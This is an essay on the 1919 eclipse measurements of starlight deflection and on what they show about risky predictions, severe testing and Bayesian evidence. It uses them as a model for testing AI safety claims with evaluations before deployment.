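# The 1919 eclipse test as a template for testing AI safety claims before deployment

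## What was predicted in 1919, and what would have counted as failure?

On 29 May 1919, two British expeditions photographed a total eclipse of the Sun, one from Sobral in northern Brazil and the other from Príncipe, an island off the west coast of Africa. They wanted to know whether the Sun's gravity bends the light of stars that lie almost behind it, and by how much. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in November 1915, predicted that a ray grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The astronomers presented their results in London in November 1919. The results favoured Einstein's figure, although one set of photographs did not, and they made him a celebrity.

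The 1919 eclipse observations became the standard example of a test that a theory could have failed. They may also help AI developers, because developers have to decide whether a system is safe before they deploy it.

### What the astronomers measured

Stars close to the Sun in the sky are normally invisible, because daylight drowns them. During a total eclipse the Moon covers the Sun's disc for a few minutes and the brighter ones show up on a photograph. The same stars also appear in the night sky some months earlier or later, when the Sun has moved to another part of the sky, and a second photograph then records where they sit when no sunlight or solar gravity interferes. If the Sun bends their light, each star in the eclipse photograph lies slightly too far from the Sun. (The ray itself bends inward, but an observer traces it straight back along the direction in which it arrives, and so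 places the star further out.)

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) is the official account. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised the work from England. Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, observed from Príncipe, and Charles Davidson observed from Sobral. The Sobral party went back to its telescopes in July to photograph the same stars before dawn. Eddington could not stay on Príncipe that long, so he relied on night photographs taken at Oxford in January and February with the same lens. The astronomers compared two glass plates by laying them face to face, so that the two images of each star nearly coincided, and measuring the small gaps between the images.

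The predicted shifts were very small. On plates from the expedition's larger telescopes, which had a focal length of 3.43 metres, the 1.75 arcseconds that Einstein's theory predicted at the Sun's edge came to about 0.03 millimetres. No usable star was right at the edge. The nearest candidate, which should have moved by about 1.3 arcseconds, was lost at Sobral in the glow of the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere. For the seven stars that the smaller Sobral telescope recorded, the theory predicted shifts of between 0.32 and 0.88 arcseconds.

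Other things also move star images about. A change of focus stretches the whole picture, and no one can lay two plates together without a slight twist or offset. Dyson and colleagues therefore wrote the displacement of each star in one direction as

ax + by + c + αEₓ

where x and y give the star's position, a, b and c absorb the stretch, the twist and the offset, Eₓ is the pattern that gravity should produce, and α is the size of the gravitational effect, the number they were after. (A matching equation covers the other direction.) The method works because the patterns differ: a stretch moves the outermost stars most, while gravity moves the innermost ones most.

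The astronomers also checked two other possible causes of an apparent shift in the stars' positions. The first was a change in the lens during the voyage. Eddington photographed the stars around Arcturus at night from Príncipe and compared the plates with Oxford photographs of the same stars. He found no displacement like the one on the eclipse plates, so a change in the lens had not produced it. The second was gas around the Sun, which could also bend light. The astronomers calculated that this would require gas as dense as air at about 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, one solar radius above the Sun's surface, and they dismissed that as out of the question.

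The choice of eclipse also mattered. In March 1917, Dyson pointed out that the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster with many bright stars, during an unusually long eclipse (Longair 2015, *Bending space–time*). Most earlier attempts had failed. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich searched old eclipse photographs but did not find enough material, and cloud kept several later expeditions from making their observations.

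### Where 1.75 arcseconds comes from

In general relativity the angle through which a mass turns a passing ray of light is, to a very good approximation,

angle = 4GM/(c²b)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass, c the speed of light and b the distance from the centre of the mass at which the ray passes. For a ray that grazes the Sun, b is the Sun's radius. With G = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, M = 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms, c = 2.998 × 10⁸ metres per second and b = 6.96 × 10⁸ metres, the sum goes:

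- 4GM = 5.31 × 10²⁰
- c²b = 6.26 × 10²⁵
- angle = 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians

A radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians is 1.75 arcseconds. Because b is in the denominator, a star that appears twice as far from the Sun's centre shifts half as much.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, so anyone who accepts the theory and knows the Sun's mass and radius must also accept a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds.

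Older physics gives half of the deflection that general relativity predicts. Pinochet (2020), in *Classical Tests of General Relativity Part II*, imagines a ray of light crossing a cabin of width l in a spacecraft that accelerates at a rate g. The light takes a time l/c to cross, and in that time the cabin's acceleration moves it ahead of the light by gl²/(2c²). To someone inside, the light appears to fall by that distance and to leave at an angle of gl/c². Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent, so the same angle should appear in a cabin at rest on the Sun, where g = GM/R² and R is the Sun's radius. If the cabin is as wide as the Sun, l = 2R and the angle is 2GM/(c²R), or about 0.87 arcseconds. The argument is rough, since the Sun's gravity is not uniform over such a distance, but the result matches the Newtonian deflection of a particle passing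 the Sun at the speed of light. The full theory doubles the angle because, as Longair explains, a mass curves space as well as time.

Einstein first arrived at the smaller number. The German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner derived a deflection from Newtonian physics in 1801, and Einstein reached essentially the same result by a different route in 1911, when he urged astronomers to look for it. *Questions related to the Deflection of Light by Gravity* (2025) gives Einstein's figures as 0.83 arcseconds in 1911 and 1.7 later. The prediction had therefore doubled before anyone managed to test it, and a clear sky at one of the early eclipses would probably have contradicted the first version. Such a revision does no harm to a test as long as it comes before the measurement. Einstein's number did not change after late 1915, three and a half years before the photographs were taken.

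### The three possible answers

Dyson and colleagues open their paper with the alternatives between which the expeditions were to decide, "apart from possible surprises":

| What gravity does to light | Deflection | Shift at the Sun's edge | Shift at two solar radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light falls according to Newton's law | 2GM/(c²b) | 0.87″ | 0.44″ |
| Light follows Einstein's theory | 4GM/(c²b) | 1.75″ | 0.88″ |

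*Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (Lemos, 2019) sets out the reasons physicists had to take both of the first two seriously. In Newton's equations the mass of a falling body cancels, so a particle of light should fall like anything else. But nineteenth-century physicists came to regard light as a wave, and saw no reason for gravity to act on a wave. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity then assigned an equivalent mass to any energy, which made it plausible again that light would fall.

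The Royal Society received the paper at the end of October 1919, when its authors already knew the results, so the paper alone cannot show that they drew up the list beforehand. An anecdote of Eddington's, retold by Lemos, is better evidence, though it also comes from a participant. The day before the expeditions left, Eddington and Dyson were discussing the half deflection and the full one when Edwin Cottingham, the clockmaker going to Príncipe, asked what it would mean if they found double Einstein's value. "Then Eddington will go mad," Dyson replied, "and you will have to come home alone!"

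The joke fairly summarises what would have counted as failure. A shift of zero or 0.87 arcseconds would have counted against Einstein and for one of his rivals. A shift of 3.5 would have meant that all three accounts were wrong. But the joke gives no limit on how far from 1.75 a measurement could fall before it counted against Einstein's theory. Neighbouring predictions differ by less than 0.9 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, so an error of half an arcsecond could put a result closer to the wrong one.

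Eddington took care not to build the answer into the analysis. At one step of the Príncipe calculation, he had to assume a provisional deflection to work out how far two plates were rotated relative to each other. He used three quarters of Einstein's value, midway between the half deflection and the full one, to "deal fairly between the two hypotheses", and later estimated how much this choice had affected the result.

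### What impressed Popper

Karl Popper, later a philosopher of science, was a student in Vienna when the news came. Popper (1957), in *Science*, describes how one can compare distances on two photographs, one taken during the eclipse and the other at night. He was struck by "the risk involved". If the effect had been definitely absent, he writes, the theory would have been refuted, because it was incompatible with certain possible observations, including results "which everybody before Einstein would have expected".

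Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, whose followers saw confirmation everywhere. Either theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it as easily as a man who gives his life to save the child, and Popper could think of no behaviour that would count against either one.

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. A prediction is risky if people who didn't have the theory behind it would expect it to fail. Riskiness is the stricter requirement. "The Sun will rise tomorrow" is falsifiable, since a dark morning would refute it, but hardly risky, because people expect a sunrise without any new theory. Neither requirement depends on perfect instruments. Popper grants that the measurements of the day could not settle the matter with complete assurance, but says that a refutation was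 clearly possible.

His remark about what everybody expected goes too far, as he admits in a footnote. About half of the effect follows from classical theory if one assumes "a ballistic theory of light", in which light is made of projectiles.

A physicist who thought of light as Soldner did in 1801 would also have expected the stars to shift outward, but by 0.87 arcseconds instead of Einstein's 1.75. If the telescopes had been able to detect a shift but not to distinguish between these amounts, the expeditions would have shown that gravity acts on light, but Einstein's theory would have gained little over Soldner's calculation. How risky a prediction is depends on which alternatives people take seriously and whether the measurement can tell them apart.

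### Safety claims about AI systems

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and wants to say that it will not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. This is a safety claim, a statement that an AI system will not cause a given harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. To support the claim, the company runs evaluations, which test what the system can do or tends to do. Deployment means making the system available for real use, either externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to the company's own staff.

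The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives several reasons to test AI systems before deploying them. Repairs after deployment disrupt the work of everyone who already relies on the system, and the remedies available at that stage have limited effect. A single model may run inside products for hospitals, banks and schools at once, so one fault can turn up in all of them. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

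So the judgement has to come early and rest largely on evaluations. But performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one experiment they describe, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests remained similar to those of more reliable models.

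The weapons example is also real. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies had neither established nor refuted the safety claim. More generally, according to the same assessment, developers cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

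Before Eddington and the other observers sailed, they knew that general relativity predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds for starlight passing the edge of the sun. A deflection of zero, or of the 0.87 arcseconds derived from Newtonian gravity, would have refuted that prediction. Can the developer of an AI system state a safety claim before release so definitely that a test could show it to be false? And if the system passes, how much has anyone learned about what it will do in use?

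## Did the 1919 measurements settle the matter as cleanly as the story says?

The expeditions brought back usable photographs from three telescopes. Two sets supported Einstein's figure. The third, taken at face value, supported half that figure, but the astronomers gave it very little weight. Since 1980, philosophers and historians have argued about whether that was justified.

### Three telescopes, three results

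Each party had an astrographic telescope, a type with a wide field of view that astronomers used for mapping the sky. The Sobral party also took a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens, as a backup. Dyson and colleagues give these deflections, in arcseconds at the Sun's edge:

| Telescope | Usable eclipse plates | Stars per plate | Deflection | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 7 | 1.98 | ± 0.12 |
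| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 5 | 1.61 | ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | up to 12 | 0.93 | none stated |

The probable error was the usual measure of uncertainty at the time. If the errors are random, the true value is as likely to lie within one probable error of the measured value as outside that range. Multiplying the probable error by 1.48 gives the standard deviation, the usual measure today, which is 0.18 arcseconds for the 4-inch telescope and 0.45 for Príncipe.

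Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, compare these figures with the predictions. The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's 1.75, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. It is more than six standard deviations from 0.87. The Príncipe result is close to 1.75 but only 1.6 standard deviations from 0.87, so it could hardly have excluded the half deflection on its own, and the case in effect rested on seven photographs from the backup telescope.

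The astronomers had good reasons to trust those seven. The star images on the eclipse plates looked much like those on the July plates. The north–south and east–west measurements, worked out separately, gave 1.94 and 2.06. The shifts also shrank with distance from the Sun roughly as the theory predicted. The nearest star moved by 1.02 arcseconds (predicted 0.88) and the farthest by 0.20 (predicted 0.32). The American astronomer Henry Norris Russell later reworked the published measurements and confirmed both the result and its stated uncertainty.

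### How a change of scale imitates gravity

Each telescope lay horizontally under a shelter, and a mirror driven by clockwork followed the stars and reflected their light into the lens. At Sobral the astrographic telescope was in good focus on the night of 27 May. After the eclipse, Davidson and his fellow observer Andrew Crommelin developed four of its plates and found the star images blurred. In a note written at 3 a.m. on 30 May, they blamed the mirror, which had expanded unevenly in the Sun's heat, and added, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." By July the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted it.

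Blurring makes a measurement less precise. A change of scale is more dangerous, because it can push the answer in one direction:

1. Suppose the heated mirror slightly enlarges the whole picture, with the Sun at its centre. Every star then appears farther from the Sun in the eclipse photograph than in the July one, which is also the effect of gravity.
2. Only the pattern of the shifts tells the two apart, so the astronomers need accurate positions for stars both near the Sun and far from it.
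3. If the positions are poor, they may put down too much of the movement to enlargement, and the deflection then comes out too small. They may also make the opposite mistake.

On the blurred Sobral plates the astronomers measured only the north–south positions, because they thought the east–west ones were of little weight. The five brightest stars, averaged over the 16 plates, gave

α + 0.243e = 0.0435

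Here α is the deflection at 50 arcminutes from the Sun's centre and e is the change of scale, both in turns of the measuring screw, each worth 12.3 arcseconds. This is one equation with two unknowns, so the deflection depends on the value of e:

- With e = 0.082, the change of scale that the astronomers had worked out from the same plates, α is 0.024. That is 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge.
- With e = 0.020, the part that the Earth's atmosphere and motion would produce even in a perfect telescope, α is 0.039. That is 1.52 arcseconds at the edge.

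(To get from α to the edge, multiply by 12.3 and then by 50/15.8, since the Sun's radius was 15.8 arcminutes.)

Getting 0.93 therefore requires assuming that the heat changed the scale, and getting 1.52 requires assuming that it only blurred the images. Dyson and colleagues printed both numbers and wrote that it was difficult to say which had happened. The same 16 photographs could match the half deflection almost exactly or come fairly close to the full one, depending on how the heat had affected the mirror during the five minutes of totality in Brazil.

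### The charge that Eddington threw out bad news

In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Dyson and Eddington of having "ignored the discrepancies" and discarded much of the data. As Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody report their argument, the astrographic telescopes at Sobral and Príncipe had produced measurements of about equal weight, so there were no decisive grounds for dismissing one set and keeping the other. They also objected that Eddington had framed the test as a choice among only three answers. They put all this down to bias: Eddington had faith in the theory and possibly thought it would be best for the world if it were true. (He was a pacifist who hoped to see British and German scientists reconciled after the war.)

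William Wallace Campbell, who led eclipse expeditions for the Lick Observatory in California, had already raised the awkward point about the two astrographic telescopes in 1923. He remarked that the African images were not as good as the Brazilian ones, yet Eddington wanted to give the African result considerable weight when the Brazilian one had received almost none. "The logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear," Campbell said.

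Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, replies that Eddington is the wrong man to accuse. Greenwich staff analysed the Sobral plates under Dyson, and their working notes have Dyson's handwriting at key points but none of Eddington's. Eddington learned of the 4-inch result from a letter, and answered that he was glad of it "not only because of theory" but because he had been unable to reconcile his own plates with the half deflection. Dyson, who must have made the decision, was moderately sceptical of general relativity. In March 1920 he told a colleague that the result "was contrary to my expectations".

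An earlier and longer paper, Kennefick's *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), adds a detail that counts against the accusation. In his first draft, Dyson took a weighted average of the two Sobral results and got 1.83, which is closer to Einstein's figure than 1.98 is. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with one that agreed "and so obtain still better agreement". Leaving out the blurred plates therefore moved the published Sobral figure away from the prediction. Eddington was hardly neutral, though, since he complained in the same letter that the average came "so near the truth".

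Dyson's scepticism makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, but he could still have misjudged the data. The best evidence on whether he did came in 1979, when Greenwich astronomers marked the centenary of Einstein's birth by remeasuring the Sobral plates with a modern machine, this time in both directions. Most of those plates had survived, but the ones from Príncipe are lost. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 and the astrographic plates 1.55 ± 0.34. The second figure almost matches the 1.52 that Dyson had printed as an alternative.

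Geoffrey Harvey, who published the new figures, still called 1.55 "a weak result". It is only two standard deviations from 0.87, and the people who did the work knew what answer to expect. Even so, it is now hard to believe that the plates ever gave good evidence for the half deflection. Andrew Murray, who wrote the software for the new analysis, concluded that the images had been less of a problem than the calculation. The 1919 team had ignored the east–west positions and so lost much of its information about the scale. Dyson was right to distrust 0.93, but the poor images were probably not the main thing wrong with it.

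Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found a statistical mistake in the 1980 paper. Earman and Glymour had treated 0.48 arcseconds, the scatter among the individual Sobral results, as the uncertainty of the average. They then compared it with 0.44 for Príncipe, which includes an allowance for systematic error (a fault that pushes every plate the same way). The comparable scatter at Príncipe was 0.22. Even with the 0.48 figure, all three telescopes together give 1.82 ± 0.16, nearer to Einstein's value than the 1.93 ± 0.17 from the two accepted sets.

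So the verdict did not depend on leaving the third set out. But a weighted average like this treats the errors as random and independent, as Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody acknowledge, and the error at Sobral was systematic. If the remeasurement is right, the 1919 analysis of one telescope was wrong by about 0.6 arcseconds, which is most of the gap between the two predictions. A critic could fairly ask how anyone knew the 4-inch telescope was free of such a fault. The agreement between its two directions was good evidence but not conclusive, and Dyson remained somewhat cautious until after the next eclipse.

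The order of events also counts in the astronomers' favour, because they doubted the plates before anyone knew what deflection the plates would give. The observers wrote their gloomy note on 30 May, and Dyson reported the bad focus to the Royal Astronomical Society on 13 June. Greenwich did not start measuring until September. But the astronomers had no written rule, made before the eclipse, about what would disqualify a plate. Developers can write such rules before they test an AI system.

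### Eddington changes his method

Eddington changed his analysis of the Príncipe plates. He had intended to work out the scale from the eclipse plates, as the Sobral party did. But cloud spoiled all but two of his 16 plates, and those two showed five stars each, too few to determine both the scale and the deflection. He therefore took the scale from his night photographs of the stars around Arcturus, which he had planned to use only as a check, and assumed that the scale had been the same during the eclipse.

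He admitted to "a change of view", since he had thought this method too risky before the expedition. He now argued that the island's temperature hardly varied, that he had taken all the relevant Príncipe plates within one degree of each other, and that the cloud had kept the Sun's heat off the mirror. Knowing the scale let him look for the full relative shift that Einstein's theory predicted between his stars, which was at most 1.2 arcseconds. Only 0.67 of that would have been left to measure if the scale had been unknown.

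Eddington's result depended heavily on the scale, for which he used the average of five estimates. He calculated that using the largest of the five, which he considered rather discordant, would have lowered his result by 0.52 arcseconds. The result would then have been about 1.1, nearer to the half deflection than to Einstein's value.

*Not Only Because of Theory* points out that Eddington's assumption is very similar to the one that changes the Sobral figure from 0.93 to 1.52. The two astrographic telescopes roughly agree if one treats them alike. But the heat had visibly affected the mirror at Sobral, and the astronomers there had no independent measurement to show that the scale had stayed the same.

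### Why nobody can test a prediction alone

An auxiliary assumption is something other than the tested claim that must hold for the prediction to follow or the measurement to be valid. The eclipse test needed many of them. The astronomers had to have the right mass and radius for the Sun, the gas around it had to be too thin to bend the light noticeably, and the calculation had to separate the change of scale from the deflection. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem drew the general conclusion that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the reasoning runs:

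- If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- O did not occur.
- So T is false, or at least one of A₁ to Aₙ is false.

The measured deflection of 0.93 arcseconds could mean that Einstein was wrong or that a mirror had warmed up, and logic alone does not tell the astronomer which. A result that matched Einstein's prediction has the same weakness, because an unnoticed enlargement of the image, if it were the right size, could have turned a true deflection of 0.87 arcseconds into a measured 1.75.

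Even the theory, T, has parts. In 1911, Einstein used only the equivalence of gravity and acceleration to predict half the deflection that his 1915 theory predicts, so the test between Newton and Einstein was also a test between two of Einstein's own predictions. A clear result of 0.87 arcseconds would have refuted the 1915 theory and supported the 1911 reasoning.

The astronomers themselves reported the evidence that least fits a simple story of prediction and refutation. General relativity also predicts that gravity shifts the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum towards the red, by about 0.008 ångströms in violet light (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The solar physicist Charles St. John had looked for this redshift without finding it. In December 1918, a few months before sailing, Eddington called the evidence "rather a severe blow" in a letter to the mathematician Hermann Weyl,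 and hoped that Weyl's own theory might resolve the problem.

Dyson and colleagues acknowledged that the disagreement, if final, would require "considerable modifications" of Einstein's theory. They still concluded that his law of gravitation appeared to be established, since it accounted for both the bending of starlight and a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Anyone who counted one failed prediction as a refutation would have wrongly rejected general relativity before the eclipse expeditions sailed. St. John reversed his verdict after the eclipse results were widely accepted, and physicists first measured the gravitational redshift unambiguously in the 1960s. But nobody in 1919 could have known this would happen, and the same patience could have led physicists to keep a false theory for decades.

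People can often check an auxiliary assumption separately, so Duhem's argument does not make every excuse equally good. The Sobral images were blurred in May and sharp in July, which was evidence against the mirror that did not depend on the size of the deflection. Dyson and colleagues offered no comparable evidence against St. John's measurements, and they acknowledged in print that the discrepancy remained open.

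### Later measurements

Dyson and colleagues had suggested repeating the observation. The next opportunity was the eclipse of 21 September 1922 in Australia, where Campbell and Robert Trümpler of the Lick Observatory obtained results that supported those of 1919. Longair reports that a separate party at Cordillo Downs, South Australia, measured a deflection of 1.77 ± 0.3 arcseconds. According to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, only the 1922 results persuaded Dyson that no unrecognised systematic error had spoiled the 1919 measurement.

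Measurements from eclipse photographs never became much more precise. A team from the University of Texas made the last professional attempt in the early 1970s and measured a deflection of 1.66 ± 0.19 arcseconds, an uncertainty no smaller than that of the 4-inch telescope in 1919.

Radio astronomers later measured the deflection far more precisely. They measure the positions of quasars, very distant objects that look like points and emit strong radio waves, and they need no eclipse because the Sun is relatively quiet at those wavelengths. Longair describes a 2004 analysis of almost two million observations of 541 radio sources. The measured deflection was 0.99992 ± 0.00023 times Einstein's prediction, whereas the half deflection would have given 0.5. These measurements have their own auxiliary assumptions, but they involve no photographic plates or sun-warmed mirror, so the faults at Sobral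 cannot explain the agreement with Einstein's prediction.

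## When does surviving a test count as evidence?

Einstein's theory passed the eclipse test, but views differ on how much support that gave it. For Karl Popper, passing meant only that an attempt to refute the theory had failed. Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, thinks passing a test supports a claim if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. Bayesians, who express degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, compare how well the rival claims predicted the result.

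### Popper and the failed refutation

Popper thought that confirmations were too easy to find. In 1919 he described a child to Alfred Adler, who had never seen the child but immediately explained the case using his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper asked how he could be so sure. "Because of my thousandfold experience," Adler replied. Popper said that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Adler had interpreted the earlier cases using his theory too, so they showed only that he could apply it to them.

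Popper concluded that a result should count in a theory's favour only when it comes from a serious but unsuccessful attempt to refute the theory, and such an attempt requires a risky prediction. He called these results "corroborating evidence". He also objected to rescuing a theory after a failure by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory. People can always do this, he wrote, but doing so lowers or destroys the theory's scientific status. His example was Marxism. Some of Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, and his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

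Popper held that corroboration does not make a theory true or even probable. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, traces this view to a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Starlight bent near the Sun in 1919, so people expect it to bend at the next eclipse. They assume that the future will resemble the past, but their only evidence for this is that it has done so before, which is circular. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's criticism and looked for a way to keep such reasoning, while Popper tried to do without it. A refutation needs only deduction. If a theory implies 1.75 arcseconds and the true figure is different, something in the theory or its auxiliary assumptions is false. But no number of successful predictions lets us deduce that the theory is true.

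### Mayo's two conditions

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, keep Popper's demand for severe tests but define severity by means of probability. A hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if:

1. x agrees with H, and
2. if H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with H less well than x does.

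They give the example of a student who earns a very high mark in a difficult exam. The mark is good evidence that she has mastered the material, because a student who had not would rarely do so well. The same mark in an exam that everyone passes would be very weak evidence. The low probability of such a mark without mastery describes what the exam can detect, not how likely she is to have mastered the material. In their words, severity measures "how well probed" a claim is rather than "how probable".

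Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, applies the idea to the claim that the deflection at the Sun's edge is more than 0.87 arcseconds, the Newtonian figure. The question is how often the eclipse telescopes would give results as high as they did if that claim were false.

- **The 4-inch telescope at Sobral** gave 1.98, more than six standard deviations above 0.87. That would practically never happen by chance, so the severity is close to 1.
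- **The Príncipe telescope** gave 1.61, about 1.6 standard deviations above 0.87. That would happen about one time in 20, so the severity is about 0.95.

Her method also gives a lower limit for the deflection, which is the measured value minus two standard deviations. The claim that the deflection exceeds this limit has a severity of at least 0.97. The limit is 1.62 for the 4-inch telescope and 0.71 for Príncipe, so by this standard the Príncipe plates did not exclude the half deflection. Eddington used a looser margin of twice the probable error, or about 1.35 standard deviations. That puts the Príncipe limit at 1.01, and he judged the plates "just about sufficient" to rule out the half deflection.

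The second condition also matters when a test finds nothing. Mayo's *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018) points out that many followers of Popper get this wrong. If all the plates had been blurred and the astronomers had found no deflection, they would not have refuted Einstein, because they would probably have missed a real deflection on such plates. In the same way, an AI evaluation that finds no misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety unless it would probably have found misbehaviour if there had been any.

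Clark Glymour, one of the two philosophers who accused Eddington of bias in 1980, objects to Mayo's measure on technical grounds. Suppose the deflection is exactly 0.87 and an astronomer accepts any claim that reaches a severity of 0.95. Random errors will lead the astronomer to wrongly accept "more than 0.87" in one experiment out of 20. Glymour shows in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that this rate stays the same however many plates each experiment uses. To lower it, the astronomer has to demand a higher severity as the number of plates grows.

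### What the 1919 numbers are worth to a Bayesian

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result on one hypothesis divided by its probability on a rival. Bayesians use it to revise the odds between the two:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

To work out the ratio for the eclipse, assume that the measuring errors are random and follow the usual bell curve. If x is the measured deflection and σ its standard deviation, the ratio in favour of Einstein's 1.75 over the Newtonian 0.87 is

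exp{[(x − 0.87)² − (x − 1.75)²] / (2σ²)}

The standard deviations come from the published probable errors, as before, and the rest is arithmetic:

| | Príncipe | Sobral, 4-inch |
|---|---|---|
| Measured deflection, x | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| Probable error | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.445 | 0.178 |
| (x − 0.87)² | 0.548 | 1.232 |
| (x − 1.75)² | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| Difference divided by 2σ² | 1.33 | 18.6 |
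| Likelihood ratio | about 4 | about 120 million |

The Príncipe plates alone would not have convinced a sceptic. If someone took only these two hypotheses seriously and gave Einstein one chance in ten, a ratio of 4 would raise that to about 30 per cent. Yet the same result passed Mayo's test with a severity of 0.95, so it would be a bad mistake to read her figure as a 95 per cent chance that Einstein was right.

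The ratio of more than 100 million to 1 for the 4-inch telescope is calculated correctly, but it holds only if there was no systematic error. We can allow for an unnoticed fault that shifted the whole result by giving it a standard deviation, s, and replacing σ² with σ² + s². The ratio then drops from 120 million to about 130 if s is 0.3 arcseconds, and to 4.5 if s is 0.6.

An allowance of 0.6 is probably too pessimistic, because the astronomers had good reasons to trust this telescope. But it isn't absurd, since the original analysis of the other Sobral telescope was wrong by about that much if the 1979 remeasurement is right. The strength of the evidence therefore depended far more on how well the astronomers had ruled out systematic errors than on the scatter among seven photographs.

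A successful prediction also raises the likelihood ratio more when it is definite. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that this is how Bayesians can explain Popper's preference for risky predictions, and that Mayo's account neglects how specific a hypothesis is. Suppose a vague theory made every deflection between 0 and 3 arcseconds equally likely. It could hardly have failed in 1919, but its probability is spread over such a wide range that the 4-inch result was about three times as probable on Einstein's theory.

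The ratio only compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, though. If someone saw the 4-inch result and then proposed that the true deflection is exactly 1.98, those plates would favor the proposal over Einstein's prediction by 2.3 to 1. Bayesians can answer that nobody had any reason to believe in 1.98 beforehand, so its odds were tiny and remain so. Many people would object more simply that the proposer had already seen the answer.

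### Is it better to predict a fact than to fit a known one?

Philosophers have long argued about that complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a consequence of a theory a prediction if no one had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if someone had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. William Whewell held a view of this kind in the nineteenth century, while John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were good for impressing "the uninformed". John Maynard Keynes later agreed with Mill that it made no difference whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first.

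General relativity is a good case for comparison because it both explained a known anomaly and predicted a new effect. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers knew this long before 1915, but nobody had yet observed the bending of starlight. A predictivist should therefore count the eclipse result as stronger evidence than Mercury's orbit.

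The historian Stephen Brush, whose work Mayo discusses, found that Mercury's orbit supported general relativity more strongly than the deflection of starlight did, because the orbit's anomaly had long been known. Scientists had already tried many Newtonian explanations for the anomaly, but none had worked. No one had yet tried to explain the deflection without general relativity.

Scientists soon proposed other explanations for the deflection. H. F. Newall suggested that the Sun's corona had acted as a lens. Frederick Lindemann replied that this would take far more matter than the corona's brightness allowed, and that comets passing through so much matter should have burned up. Alexander Anderson attributed the deflection to the cooling of the air in the Moon's shadow, and Eddington answered that the temperature would have had to fall much further than it did. Oliver Lodge proposed changes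 in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lindemann found that Lodge's idea required different constants for the deflection, for Mercury's orbit and for the shift of spectral lines. By about 1921 these attempts had failed, which made the deflection better evidence for Einstein than it had been in November 1919, although the photographs were the same.

Lodge announced before the results came in that he would find a Newtonian explanation if they matched Einstein's figure, but announcing this early did not make his explanation any better.

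Mayo concludes that novelty matters only as a sign of severity. People who build a hypothesis to fit known facts can often make it fit whether or not it is true, which is why accommodation is distrusted. But a fit with known facts is not always so easy to get. Within a day of the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Their claims fitted the facts, but were very weak evidence because the callers had heard the news. Less than a week later, investigators traced the van that carried the bomb, using a number on a piece of its chassis, and identified the man who had rented it. They too had fitted a hypothesis to evidence they already had, but that number would have been very unlikely to lead them to him if he had rented a different van.

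The eclipse analysis breaks any strict rule against using data twice. The astronomers used the same plates to work out both the change of scale and the deflection, and they used the blurred Sobral plates to decide that those plates were unreliable. Mayo thinks this was legitimate because the procedure would rarely have led them to a false conclusion.

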